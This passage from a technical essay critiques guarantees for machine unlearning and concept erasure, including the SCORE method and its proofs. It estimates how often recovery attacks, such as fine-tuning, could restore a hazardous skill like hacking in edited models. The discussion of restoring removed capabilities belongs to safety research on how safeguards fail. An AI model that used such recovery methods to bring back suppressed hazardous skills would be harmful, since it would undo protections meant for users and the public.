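The developer therefore can't remove more than the difference between the domains, plus a small allowance. If ordinary programming teaches much of what hacking requires, D is small for that part of the skill, and deleting hacking examples won't remove that part. The definition also applies to the data, not to a particular trained model.

Fu and colleagues aim for a guarantee about the concept itself. Their method, SCORE, trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to work out from each picture whether the prompt contained the concept. The goal is that pictures have the same distribution whether it did or not:

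P(picture | concept in prompt) = P(picture | concept not in prompt)

This is a d' of zero for an observer who sees only the pictures. But the definition requires only that the prompt make no difference, so a generator that put a church in every picture would also meet it.

The proofs also have gaps. Fu and colleagues argue that independence on average over ordinary prompts carries over to prompts that an attacker has designed, but independence on average doesn't guarantee independence on rare prompts. They limit the remaining information to log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator, and conclude that the leak vanishes as e approaches one half, but the formula goes to infinity there. A standard inequality does give the result they wanted, because it limits the information to 1 − 2e bits when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. That limit covers only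 the pictures, though, and someone with the weights could fine-tune the generator.

A guarantee about training data can still be part of an argument about a capability if someone also tests the reference model. Suppose a recovery attack brings out a hazardous skill in 1% of never-learned models, and a certificate limits μ to 0.5 for the comparison with edited ones. The same attack can then succeed on at most

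Φ(z(0.01) + 0.5) = 3.4%

of edited models. If the attack succeeds on half of the never-learned models, the limit is 69%, and the certificate offers little protection. The test of the reference model is an ordinary capability test, and it is easier than auditing an edited model because no edit could have hidden the skill. But somebody has to train that reference model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* makes a similar objection to the whole approach, since a guarantee relative to a retrained model is hard to check when the retrained model doesn't exist.
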